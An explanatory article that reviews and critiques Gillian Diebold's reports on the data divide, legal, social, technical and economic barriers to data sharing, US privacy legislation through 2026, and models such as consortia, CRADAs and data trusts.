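# Gillian Diebold on data sharing and a national data strategy for the United States

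## Diebold's reports and the idea of a data divide

Gillian Diebold was a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington, London and Brussels. In 2022 and 2023 she wrote a series of reports arguing that the United States collects and shares too little data. She starts with people about whom nobody has gathered enough data, such as tenants with no credit history or patients whose ancestry is rare in genetic databases. Much of the public debate about data focuses instead on privacy and how to limit what companies and governments gather.

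The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit founded in 2006. Daniel Castro heads the Center, which aims to promote policies that get the most out of data-driven innovation, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center*. ITIF believes that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that policies which put individual self-interest ahead of the public interest almost always do harm. The second belief is relevant to Diebold's recurring complaint that privacy law protects individuals without accounting for everyone else.

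ITIF takes money from corporations, foundations and individuals. In July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* listed those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Visa, Pfizer and one anonymous donor. The list gives no amounts and does not cover the years when Diebold was writing. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page shows one grant from that period, $100,000 in general support awarded in November 2020 for two years. Readers should know that several of ITIF's corporate supporters would gain from looser rules on data, though this doesn't make Diebold's arguments wrong, and ITIF says it keeps its editorial independence.

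The series opens with Diebold's *Closing the Data Divide for a More Equitable U.S. Digital Economy* (2022), published on 22 August. A short commentary on China's new data agency followed on 12 April 2023, and *Digital Equity 2.0* (2023), by Diebold and Castro, on 8 May. On 5 September Diebold published a comparison of data policies around the world, and on 25 September *Overcoming Barriers to Data Sharing in the United States* (2023), which covers legal, social, technical and economic obstacles. The last report, *Exploring Data-Sharing Models to Maximize Benefits From Data* (2023), covers six ways of organising data sharing. Its PDF is dated 16 October, but ITIF's *Gillian Diebold* page lists it under 2 October. Diebold had left ITIF by then, as its press release of 25 September, *New Report Urges Policymakers to Address Barriers to Data Sharing* (2023), describes Diebold as "a former policy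 analyst".

### Four terms and one example

Diebold uses "data sharing" to mean making data accessible to others, within or between organisations, or between individuals and organisations. One example from Diebold's barriers report, a large credit card company, is enough to explain the other terms.

A company keeps records of what its customers buy because it has to bill them. If those records sit in the company's own systems, closed to outsiders and incompatible with other datasets, they are a data silo. If the company lets government economists use the records to assess the economy, it is sharing data. The economists are making secondary use of the data, which means using it for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. The company still has all its records after sharing them because data is nonrival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Diebold contrasts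 data with land and oil on this point.

Much of the economic case for sharing data rests on nonrivalry, which means that one organisation's use of data doesn't reduce the supply for others. But a dataset may well become less valuable to its first holder once a competitor has it, and a cardholder may lose privacy when a second organisation can read their purchases.

### Too little data about some people

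Diebold uses the term "data divide" for the social and economic inequalities that arise when organisations collect or use too little good data about some people or communities. The idea predates the series. Castro had just published *The Rise of Data Poverty in America* when the lawyer Christopher Wolf interviewed him in 2014 for *Empowering Big Data To Empower Groups*. Wolf quotes a definition from the paper that is almost word for word the one Diebold uses eight years later, and Diebold credits the paper. The 2022 report adds a long survey of the gaps, grouped by system (schools, hospitals, credit reporting), place and demographic group.

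The digital divide exists because some people lack broadband, a computer or the skill to use them. Diebold distinguishes it from the data divide by whether one unit of the good can replace another. Internet service from one provider is about as useful as service from the next, so a government can close the digital divide by subsidising a standard product. Data isn't interchangeable in this way, since someone else's health record doesn't help a patient who lacks one. Closing a data divide therefore requires collecting data about the particular people or places that are missing.

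Diebold's clearest example is an invented city where four different things go wrong. The city installs pollen monitors in four of its five neighbourhoods, and the monitors measure only grass and weed pollen. Residents get an app that combines the readings with the allergy information in their electronic health records and predicts whether they will have a bad day for allergies.

| | Representativeness: the data gives a false picture | Availability: the data needed isn't there |
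| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | A resident of the fifth neighbourhood gets an inaccurate forecast | A resident whose health record lacks allergy information gets no forecast |
| A group | City planners misjudge how landscaping will affect people with tree-pollen allergies | People with tree-pollen allergies get no forecast |

The repairs also differ. The city has to monitor the fifth neighbourhood, measure tree pollen and get everyone's allergies into their health records. The first two collect data about air, while the third puts named people's medical information where an app can read it. Diebold treats all three as the same kind of improvement, which causes much of the later trouble.

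Diebold reports that in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, only 20 states published separate figures for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Some states counted them together with Asians, a grouping the federal government had stopped using more than two decades earlier. As a result, people in those communities could not tell how much danger they were in.

The main example from finance is credit scoring. Credit bureaus look at how people have repaid loans, so a tenant who has always paid the rent on time but has never borrowed has almost nothing on file and may get a low or misleading score. Diebold wants rent, utility and phone payments to count toward credit scores. In public housing, the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records of federal agencies, stops the Department of Housing and Urban Development from reporting on-time rent without the tenant's prior consent. Diebold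 cites a study by the department that found that reporting full rental histories benefits public housing tenants and makes their scores more accurate.

The example is a good one, but less straightforward than it first looks. The law allows the reporting but requires the department to ask first. A full rental history also includes missed rent payments, so reporting can help tenants on average but leave a tenant who fell behind after losing a job with a worse record than before.

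Outside research gives some support to the basic claim that poorer people are less visible in data. *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) describes research by Tucker in which missing and incorrect algorithmic predictions about people correlated strongly with wealth, education and home ownership. The people the algorithms miss probably keep a little more privacy, a side effect Diebold doesn't discuss.

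The gap in data isn't always between rich and poor, even in Diebold's own evidence. In Chicago's Array of Things, a network of street sensors with 126 nodes as of 2020, census tracts in the highest and lowest tenths by income were likely to have a sensor, while those in between mostly had none. Diebold uses "data divide" sometimes for the gap in data and sometimes for the inequalities that follow from it. The difference matters in Chicago, where there is plainly a gap, but Diebold doesn't say whether it leaves anyone in a middle-income tract worse off.

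### What Diebold would do about it

Diebold's nine recommendations from 2022 are mostly about better measurement. Diebold wants federal surveys to work with grassroots organisations to reach communities that rarely respond, and agencies to use the same definitions (federal bodies have 23 different terms for sexual violence). The government should set quality standards for the data it buys, bring private and crowdsourced data into official datasets, and document the known faults of datasets that developers use to train AI. Programs that pay for broadband should also pay for data systems. A bipartisan commission would study the rest. Diebold sensibly puts gaps in public services first and says that equal ownership of smartwatches may cost more than it is worth.

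Unlike any of the nine, *Digital Equity 2.0* calls on Congress to loosen privacy law, and puts this first. Diebold and Castro want a national privacy law that overrides state laws, changes to the federal laws on health and education records, and an end to data minimization, the rule that an organisation may collect, use or share only the data it needs for a stated purpose. They also call for more sensors in cities, more open government data, and an easy way for patients to donate their records to medical research. The 2022 report treats privacy fears as one of several reasons the country has failed to measure some of its people properly, while *Digital Equity 2.0*, from 2023, treats the attitude to privacy as the main thing to fix.

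### Hold back or go ahead

Diebold and Castro present policymakers with two "starkly different options". The first is to hold back data collection and data-driven technology until they are equitable for everyone. The second is to let the technology advance while working to widen access. They argue that the United States chose the second option for the internet and is now considering the first for data.

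Figures on federal programs and broadband subscriptions support the internet half of the argument. Fifteen federal agencies run 133 programs against the digital divide, and the programs with broadband as their main purpose had more than $48.9 billion before the large spending laws of 2020 and 2021. Broadband subscription rose from roughly 65 percent of Americans in 2010 to 90 percent of households in 2019, though the switch from counting people to counting households makes the comparison loose. Most of those without broadband got it, and people who already had it did not have to wait for them.

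Supporters of option A are much harder to find. Diebold and Castro write that many people either ignore the data divide or want to close it by collecting far less data, citing a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of Americans' views on data collection and security. A survey of attitudes doesn't show that anybody has proposed such a policy. They also criticise an Illinois law that requires informed consent before a company collects biometric data such as fingerprints, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits firms to the data they need for a specific purpose. These rules may well be too strict, but neither requires a company to wait until its product works equally well for everyone.

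The choice also leaves out intermediate options, some of the best of which are in Diebold's own work. The 2022 report asks the Department of Energy to require citywide deployment when it funds pools of smart-city energy data, so the technology would go ahead on condition that it covered poor neighbourhoods too. Diebold also complains that federal rules require only male dummies in the driver's seat in key crash tests. If regulators required a female dummy as well, they would hold back any car that failed with it, but carmakers would still be able to make cars. That would apply option A to one product and one kind of harm.

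More importantly, the comparison understates the harm people can suffer before the gap is closed. A household waiting for broadband goes without it, but a person whom the data misdescribes may get the wrong treatment or an unfair refusal. Diebold acknowledged in 2022 that data-driven decisions may be "wrong or harmful" for people the data leaves out. Going ahead first and closing the gap later does little harm with a pollen app, but in lending or medical diagnosis it can seriously harm the people the policy is supposed to help. Option B seems right as a default, with testing before release where mistakes do serious damage.

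### When being counted does harm

Everything so far assumes that more data about a community is good for it, which Diebold knows is contested. The 2022 report cites the scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein on the "paradox of exposure", in which the groups with the most to gain from appearing in data also run the greatest risk from it. But Diebold uses the paradox to explain why some people, from undocumented immigrants to the ultra-rich, decline to take part. Refusing may be the right decision for an immigrant, even though it creates a data-quality problem for the statistician.

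Surveillance is the obvious danger. According to *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), companies and governments can use the search for fairer algorithms to justify more monitoring, and invasive data collection meant to improve services routinely makes at-risk communities "hypervisible". Diebold mentions a relevant case in 2022 but does not ask how it affects residents. Microphones that detect gunshots and alert the police cover about a quarter of Washington, D.C., mostly in lower-income neighbourhoods. A year later, Diebold and Castro recommend that city governments set up pilot programs for gunshot detection.

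Small groups face a further risk because their members are easy to identify even when names are removed. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022), a workshop report, concludes that this risk falls disproportionately on people with rarer health conditions and on racial and ethnic minorities. The usual privacy protections can leave the same minorities under-represented in the data available to researchers. Diebold describes this result among American Indians and Alaska Natives, whose figures statisticians often replace with an asterisk, sometimes to protect confidentiality. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) argues that people with rare disabilities have good reason to withhold their data, that AI systems work less well for them as a result, and that stronger privacy protection is therefore part of the solution. If that is right, privacy law can help to close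 a data divide, and Diebold and Castro are wrong to treat it mainly as an obstacle.

Diebold responds that many fears about privacy and surveillance are "unwarranted" and that for some minority communities the greater risk is too little good data. For the remaining risks, the proposed remedies are privacy-enhancing technologies, such as removing identities from records or analysing data while it stays encrypted, and a federal law that would let people correct their data and move it elsewhere. Castro replied to Wolf in 2014 that discrimination is illegal however the discriminator obtained the information, and that data helps to expose it. Diebold and Castro also concede that collecting more data without improving its quality "will create needless surveillance".

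The technical part of the reply works best for research on groups. A scientist can study how a drug affects Pacific Islanders without knowing anyone's name, but a lender deciding on one applicant or a doctor treating one patient needs to know who that person is. Removing identities therefore can't protect people in the individual row of the pollen table. Encryption also doesn't protect people from an organisation that is entitled to read the answer, so it wouldn't address the undocumented immigrant's fear of what an agency might legally do with its own records.

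*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that people in a representative dataset may still have no control over its use and gain nothing from it. *Beneficial Visibility Agency and Inclusion in the Digital Public*, which draws on South African constitutional law, proposes a position between total exposure and total concealment, in which women have more control over how they appear in data. Diebold and Castro come closest to this with data donation, in which patients decide whether to share their records. But a patient who donates a record to cancer research will usually want it used only for that, and Diebold and Castro would abolish data minimization, one of the rules that could hold the recipient to that purpose.

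## What stops data being shared, and the proposed remedies

Data minimization is only one of the barriers to data sharing in Diebold's report, which groups them as legal, social, technical and economic. These barriers tend to occur together. A school district that won't pool its student records may fear a lawsuit, angry parents and the cost of converting its files, so it may still refuse after one of those barriers is removed.

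### Five federal privacy laws

The United States has no general law on personal data. Federal law mostly protects data according to who holds it, and Diebold discusses five laws.

| Law | Who holds the data | Main limit on sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal agencies | An agency needs the person's written consent, unless one of 12 exceptions applies |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Health care organisations and their business associates | They may share only as the rules permit, for example for public health |
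| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Schools and other educational bodies | The recipient may not pass identifiable records on without consent from the parent or eligible student |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) | Financial institutions | They must notify customers and let them opt out before sharing with unaffiliated companies |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) | Online services for children under 13 | Parents must consent, and may allow collection while refusing disclosure to third parties |

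HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule shows how such laws limit secondary use. A hospital should share no more of a record than a specific purpose requires. Suppose a researcher studying heart disease asks for patient records. The hospital can send blood pressure readings and prescriptions but should leave out psychiatric notes, because the study doesn't need them. If another researcher later suspects a link between heart disease and depression, they can't use that dataset to test the idea and have to start again.

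Diebold argues that the rule can hinder research in fields such as genomics, where databases already under-represent some races and ethnicities, but doesn't name a study that the rule has stopped. The rule has large exceptions. It doesn't apply when a patient has authorised the disclosure in writing, or when one provider sends records to another for treatment.

Diebold wants Congress to set up a bipartisan taskforce to loosen HIPAA, FERPA and the Privacy Act. It would examine whether data minimization and purpose specification, the rule that data may be used only for purposes stated when it was collected, are too restrictive. *Digital Equity 2.0* goes further and calls for ending data minimization outright. The taskforce would also propose a law overriding state privacy laws, and federal agencies would write model contracts for data sharing.

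### The case for the two rules

Diebold complains that these requirements protect individuals but "do nothing to advance societal" interests. Minimization does limit what thieves can steal, and purpose specification lets people know what they are agreeing to.

Both rules also protect people who never read what they agree to. At a House hearing in June 2026, the Republican congressman Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). If a legislator at a privacy hearing does this, most other people probably do too. If so, consent is weak protection without some limit on what companies may ask for.

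Research on health records gives a better idea of the drawbacks of privacy law. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2008) studied 2,910 American hospitals and estimated that state privacy laws reduced the adoption of electronic medical records by 24 percent. By 2002 about half the states had such laws, which restricted hospitals from disclosing patient information without the patient's express authorisation. Those states were also richer and more populous, so a simple comparison with other states could mislead. Miller and Tucker controlled for such differences and isolated the variation in law that comes from residents' attitudes to privacy, which they measured by sign-ups to the "Do Not Call" list and opposition to national identity cards.

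Electronic records are more useful to a hospital if its neighbours have them too, because the hospitals can then exchange patient histories. In states without a hospital privacy law, one hospital's adoption of electronic records raised the probability of a neighbour's adoption by about 7 percent, but in states with such a law the effect was tiny and statistically insignificant.

This is better evidence for Diebold's view than anything in the barriers report, which doesn't cite it. But the method assumes that residents' attitudes affect hospitals only through the law. If people who oppose identity cards also object to computerised medical records, hospitals might have avoided them even without the law. Miller and Tucker found no significant effect on the adoption of software without network benefits, which is reassuring, though patients may also worry less about such software.

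*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) found more mixed results for health information exchanges, the networks that pass records between providers. Simmons (2016) explains in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* that the study compared health care markets using half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009. Privacy law alone reduced the number of exchanges, and financial and other incentives without privacy rules produced no measurable gain. Only states that combined incentives with a patient-consent requirement saw a net increase. Markets in those states were 11 percent more likely to have a working exchange, and the exchanges reported less trouble over privacy. States that passed both kinds of law may have been more serious about exchange, but it is plausible that patients and hospitals joined more readily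 because they had a say.

Consent requirements can limit data sharing even after an exchange is running. *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems* found that lighter consent processes appeared to increase the volume of exchange substantially, as did software that automatically looks for a patient's outside records.

These studies examine consent and disclosure, so they don't directly test minimization or purpose specification. They support Diebold's view that privacy law imposes burdens. They also suggest that consent rules can benefit society as well as individuals by helping to create the exchanges Diebold wants.

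### Privacy bills in Congress

Diebold criticised the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, for adding a minimum-necessary clause without harmonising HIPAA or FERPA, but thought a single national law would at least replace the patchwork of state laws. A successor bill failed in 2024 before a full committee vote, according to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*.

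The latest attempt at a federal privacy law is the SECURE Data Act, which the Republican congressman John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*). Twenty-two states now have privacy laws, and the bill would override any state law related to its provisions. The law firm Finnegan thinks this could include the Illinois biometric law that Diebold and Castro criticised. According to Roll Call, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Californians would lose the right to have all data brokers delete their data with a single request.

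The bill keeps data minimization, but only for purposes that a company chooses and discloses. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the June hearing that businesses could go on collecting data as they pleased if they mentioned it in a privacy policy. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, calls the bill a major step back from earlier ones. The bill would give Diebold national preemption, but a vaguely worded policy might satisfy its minimization rule.

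A separate bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would rewrite GLBA. It would also override state laws, but it would set a tighter limit by generally allowing financial institutions to collect only the data they reasonably need to provide a product or service, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026). The compliance vendor Captain Compliance counted 49 federal privacy bills by September 2026 (*Federal privacy legislation in 2026*). None appears to have become a general privacy law.

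Preemption seems worth having if the national standard is about as strong as the better state laws. Businesses would save the cost of following many sets of rules, and people in states without a privacy law would gain one. Diebold's proposal to combine preemption with weaker limits on collection would take protection away from people who already have it.

### The 2025 order on information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to "eliminate information silos" by having federal agencies share unclassified data with each other to fight fraud and waste. The order removed barriers between agencies, but Diebold had wanted Congress to update the Privacy Act first.

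Aaronson and Moreno argue in *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* that a unified federal dataset would appear to break the Privacy Act. It would also be easier to hack than many separate ones, and officials could use it to profile people or target those out of favour. They predict that people who distrust the government with their data may lie or stop providing it, which would make federal data less accurate and less representative. More sharing could therefore widen what Diebold calls the data divide.

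Aaronson and Moreno want Congress to forbid such a dataset and to narrow the Privacy Act's exception for "routine" uses, meaning uses compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the data. Diebold had noted that agencies often use this exception to share data with each other and with law enforcement.

On 3 December 2026, Democratic Congresswoman April McClain Delaney introduced a bill that would let courts order agencies to stop improper data sharing (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). The bill responds to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff accessed and shared sensitive data across the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The announcement links to an October post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital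 rights group, about a court ruling that the federal personnel office had unlawfully disclosed records to DOGE.

None of this refutes Diebold, who proposed bipartisan legislation, but it does show that some silos are useful. Keeping tax records away from immigration officers is inefficient, but it keeps people willing to file taxes. Diebold's own example is a more sympathetic case for sharing. Local homelessness programs often can't share their data with the housing department because of jurisdictional rules and the difficulty of anonymising it. Congress could allow that sharing for planning and statistics while banning any use against the people in the records. That would be a form of purpose specification, which suggests that the rule can make sharing acceptable as well as restrict it.

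### inBloom and public trust

Diebold's main example of a social barrier is inBloom, a nonprofit that tried to build a shared platform for student data across several states, with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. Diebold writes that it shut down within a year of its launch. But Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017), in *The Legacy of inBloom*, which Diebold cites, report that it was funded in 2011, launched publicly in February 2013 and announced its closure in April 2014, 14 months after the launch. Herold (2017), in *New Autopsy of inBloom Re-ignites Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*, also dates the launch to 2013 and the closure to 2014.

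Diebold mainly blames "entrenched privacy concerns and hostility toward data-driven education" for inBloom's failure, but also acknowledges a "glaring lack of community dialogue". Bulger and colleagues, who interviewed 18 people involved with the project, put more of the blame on inBloom itself, because it never explained its benefits well enough to win over parents and schools. A foundation official's 2011 blog post introducing the project didn't contain the words "data" or "privacy".

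inBloom also began with a big public launch when it might have started with a quiet pilot, a choice its former chief executive contrasted with "walk before you run". School districts wanted to host their own copies of the system, and inBloom refused. The companies that managed schools' records didn't want to lose control of them, and one technical expert told the researchers that inBloom was "already dying on the buy-in" for this reason. That is an economic barrier, and reassuring parents would not have removed it.

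The timing was also bad, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance and a large data breach at the retailer Target both came in 2013. inBloom's coalition shrank from nine states to three in seven months, according to Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017).

Diebold is right that some of the opposition was unfair. A Microsoft director told Monica Bulger and colleagues that inBloom had better security than most school districts, and Bulger said most current education platforms would fail the checklist inBloom faced. Schools have since drifted towards closed, proprietary systems, which are hardly more transparent. But a project that asks for children's records has to show parents what they get in return, which inBloom failed to do.

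### Are most Americans privacy pragmatists?

Diebold believes opponents of data sharing are unrepresentative because most Americans are "privacy pragmatists" who will trade some privacy for a benefit. The term comes from the scholar Alan Westin, who sorted consumers into pragmatists, fundamentalists and the unconcerned.

Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban tested these categories in nationwide telephone surveys for a 2014 article, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin’s Privacy Classifications of Consumers*. They found that consumers have large gaps in their knowledge of business practices and legal protections. People whom Westin would call pragmatists also behaved differently from his model when researchers presented them directly with the trade.

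The Niskanen Center's *Against privacy fundamentalism in the United States* defends the categories by arguing that people value other things besides privacy and rank them differently. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that most people are making informed trade-offs. Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an online field experiment on why people who say they care about privacy still disclose their data, and attributes the apparent inconsistency to uncertainty about the risk. Even on electronic medical records, where the benefits are fairly clear, a 2005 Harris poll quoted by Miller and Tucker found opinion almost evenly split, with 48 percent thinking the benefits outweighed the privacy risks and 47 percent thinking the reverse.

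To reduce distrust, Diebold wants federal agencies to run data literacy programs with local organisations. Explaining who will use a dataset and how they will protect it would have helped inBloom. But Diebold also wants the programs to "promote positive perceptions of data", which is closer to advertising. People who learn how companies use their data may well decide to share less, and agencies running an honest program would have to accept that.

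Data donation, in which people choose to give their data away, is a better idea. Banks send customers privacy notices that explain how to opt out of sharing. Diebold would change the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) so that customers could also opt in to donating their data, for instance to researchers who study graduates' incomes. Certified electronic health record systems would have to let patients opt in to donating their data for medical research.

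Very few people may donate their data, however. Japan has set up more than 400 health information exchanges since the 2000s, yet only 1 percent of the population has registered, according to *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan*, which suggests the consent process as a possible cause. Those patients stood to gain better care for themselves, while data donors mostly help strangers. Donors are also unlikely to be typical. If people who distrust hospitals don't donate, the new dataset will have the same gaps as the old ones. Donation is worth offering because it respects people's choices, but it probably won't do much to close the data divide.

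### Standards and formats

Organisations that are willing to share their data may still be unable to combine it. Diebold gives the example of agencies that measure debris flow, smoke or drought differently, which makes it hard to tell how well a community could withstand a disaster. Differences in metadata, the description of what a dataset contains and how it was collected, cause similar problems.

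One successful data standard is the General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS), a format for public transport schedules that Google and Portland's transit agency, TriMet, developed in 2005. An agency that publishes its timetable in this format can have it appear in Google Maps and other services. Diebold wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to give guidance or training to groups developing standards in other important areas, and to offer grants where nobody is coordinating the work.

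Common data standards are the least controversial of Diebold's remedies, and probably a cheap one. But GTFS, the standard format for transit timetables, had unusual advantages that health care lacked. Timetables contain no personal data, agencies want passengers to see them, and Google already had a popular product that could use them. *Meaningful use* (Furukawa, 2013) attributes America's limited infrastructure for exchanging health information to fragmented institutions and competition as well as a lack of standards. Congress authorised billions of dollars in 2009 to encourage electronic records and their exchange.

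Data holders may also choose incompatible systems. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals in states with privacy laws were less likely to buy software that worked easily with neighbouring hospitals' systems, presumably because they expected to exchange less data. A NIST standard alone wouldn't change that decision.

### Too many owners, or too little reason to share

Diebold describes the economic barrier as a tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because too many holders can each block its use. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, where too many people use a shared pasture or fishery and ruin it. Overuse isn't the danger with data because it is nonrival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

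Diebold's explanation conflates two problems. One is that a single refusal can block a project. If a dataset is useful only when 20 hospitals all contribute, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is only about 36 percent. Each hospital can also hold out for a better deal, since the project fails without it.

The other problem is weak incentives, which can arise even when data has a single owner. Suppose a company would spend $2 million cleaning and anonymising its data, gain $500,000 from publishing it, and save other people $10 million. The company would lose $1.5 million by sharing, so it keeps the data to itself even though nobody is stopping it. Diebold lists costs of this kind, including storage, anonymisation and the legal risk of getting it wrong.

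Blocking and weak incentives need different remedies. To overcome blocking, a government can remove the veto, for instance by requiring every holder to contribute, as public health laws do when they make certain facilities report infectious diseases. Paying each holder may only encourage it to ask for more. Where the incentive is weak, a payment of slightly more than $1.5 million would be enough in the example, and a consortium whose members get each other's data in return for their own might also work. Weak incentives are probably the more common problem, because most datasets remain useful when one contributor is missing.

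Diebold cites the European Union's Data Act as a remedy for fragmented ownership. It requires companies to give data to public institutions in cases of "exceptional need", with some compensation. Diebold concedes that this may look extreme and recommends only that American policymakers look for cases of fragmentation and study solutions. The rule is an odd fit for this problem, since a government could also use it against a single company that owns a whole dataset. It makes most sense in an emergency such as a flood or an epidemic, when there is no time to negotiate. Used routinely, it could discourage companies from collecting useful data.

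Diebold also suggests that the federal health department identify more cases in which providers should open electronic health records to outsiders for "high-impact medical research" without prior authorization. This is in tension with data donation, which relies on people choosing to share their data. The proposal also treats each patient as able to block the research, though a refusal usually removes only that patient's record.

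A good argument for the proposal is that patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so research on volunteers can give wrong answers about everyone else. The argument is strongest when researchers never see names and an independent board has approved the study. Diebold specifies neither condition and sets no limit on what researchers may do with the records afterwards.

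## Six ways to organise data sharing

How the parties organise data sharing largely determines what researchers can do with the records they receive. In *Exploring Data-Sharing Models*, Diebold compares six arrangements, which differ in who contributes the data, who gets access, who holds it and who benefits.

| Model | Who contributes | Who gets access | Who holds the data | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
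| Partnership | Two parties | The two parties | Either or both | The two parties |
| Consortium | The members | Members only | Varies | The members |
| Data trust | Individuals and organisations | Users the trustee approves | An independent trustee | The people the data describes |
| Data cooperative | Individual members | Members and their chosen buyers | The cooperative | The members |
| Federated analytics | Several data holders | Analysts, who see only combined results | Each original holder | Holders and analysts |
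| CRADA | A government laboratory and an outside partner | Both parties, and sometimes the public | Either or both | The partner and the public |

Diebold doesn't favour any one model, because different models suit different needs. Several of the report's examples have had problems since 2023, so they are now a better test of the models than they were then.

### Partnerships and the sale of 23andMe

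In a data-sharing partnership, two parties agree how each may use the data and who will own any resulting intellectual property. The main weakness is that these agreements are hard to negotiate, because competitors worry about trade secrets and antitrust law, their datasets may differ in quality, and organisations often start each contract from scratch.

Diebold wants federal agencies to publish a model contract that organisations can adapt, with terms on the type of data, how long the recipient may keep it and who owns the results. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would explain how to use it without breaking the rules on collusion. Singapore already publishes similar guidance, which Diebold credits with speeding up research and innovation there. The only source for this is a Singaporean agency's own page on its Trusted Data Sharing Framework, so the size of the benefit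 is unclear. But a template costs little to write and would probably save some legal fees.

The report's example of a partnership is 23andMe, a genetics company whose customers could choose to let researchers study their DNA and answers to health questions. In 2023, a data breach exposed the personal information of 6.9 million customers. The resulting settlements total about $70 million, including $46.75 million for victims, according to Maxwell's *23andMe to Pay $70 Million In Victim and State Settlements* (2026).

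23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and about 1.9 million customers, or 15 percent, then asked it to delete their data, as Fortune (2025) reported. Regeneron, a drug company, won the auction with a bid of $256 million. According to OPB (2025), more than two dozen states sued to stop the sale, arguing that genetic information isn't like the property normally sold in a bankruptcy. The TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had just set up, then bought the company for $305 million in a second round of bidding.

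23andMe announced that TTAM would follow the existing privacy policies "in perpetuity" and let customers change their minds about taking part in research. According to The Record, TTAM will also keep sharing de-identified data for research and will sometimes sell it.

The breach is weak evidence against partnerships, since thieves could have attacked any organisation that held so much genetic data in one place. The sale is more relevant because customers had agreed to share their DNA with one company and had no independent party to help choose its successor, so state governments stepped in. Diebold's list of terms for the model contract doesn't mention insolvency. A good model contract would require an insolvent recipient to return or delete the data, or at least to ask contributors for consent again before a new owner takes over.

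### CRADAs and NOAA's weather data

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract between a government laboratory and an outside partner, such as a company or university, usually to turn research into a product. Both sides can provide staff, facilities, equipment and data, but only the partner can provide money. The partner can patent what it invents, and the government gets a licence to use it.

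Diebold's example is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Public demand for its radar data, satellite images and climate records had outgrown its budget and systems. In 2015 it began enlisting companies including IBM, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to help people find and use the data. Diebold reports that this reduced the load on NOAA's systems and gave the companies new business opportunities.

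It's a good example of public access to data, but an easy one, because radar images of storms don't require anyone's consent and NOAA already wanted everyone to have its data. The agency lacked computing capacity, and the companies had plenty. A CRADA would do less for a hospital that has the capacity to share its records but fears a lawsuit.

Diebold notes that CRADAs also run project by project, so they don't guarantee a lasting partnership. This suits developing a single product better than maintaining a public archive that forecasters need every day. Diebold writes that CRADAs have no impact on government budgets, but staff and laboratories cost money even when an agency has already paid for them. A laboratory may also have to withhold results for a while so that its partner can apply for patents.

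Diebold recommends that Congress ask the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, which kinds of research gain most from CRADAs and which agencies should make better use of them. The office could also usefully count the staff time involved.

### Consortia and the tipping point

A data consortium is a group of organisations that pool their data for their mutual benefit. Towns along a river might share measurements of bacteria in the water, or online marketplaces might exchange information about sellers of counterfeit goods. Only members can use the data, and they typically must contribute some of their own, so membership becomes more attractive as the group grows. Diebold uses the term "tipping point" for the stage at which organisations are better off inside the group than outside it.

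To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose that joining costs a firm $3 million and each other member's data is worth $0.5 million to it. A firm that joins when *n* others are already members gains (0.5*n* − 3) million dollars.

| Other members already in | Value of their data | Gain or loss from joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | −$3 million |
| 4 | $2 million | −$1 million |
| 6 | $3 million | $0 |
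| 7 | $3.5 million | +$0.5 million |

A firm gains from joining the consortium only once more than six others have joined. If every firm decides based only on the current membership, the consortium never starts, even though all the firms would gain from a group of eight.

Diebold says consortia need to consider incentives for early members but doesn't say which. A sponsor could subsidise early members by covering each one's loss at the time it joins. It would pay $3 million to the first, $2.5 million to the second and so on, for a total of $10.5 million, after which firms would join without help. A conditional pledge is much cheaper. Each firm promises to join if at least seven others do, so nobody risks $3 million on a group that stays small, and the sponsor pays only for the paperwork.

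Diebold recommends that federal agencies catalogue existing consortia and help create new ones that cross sectors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, could bring together other agencies and private companies to share data on disasters, and could easily collect pledges from them.

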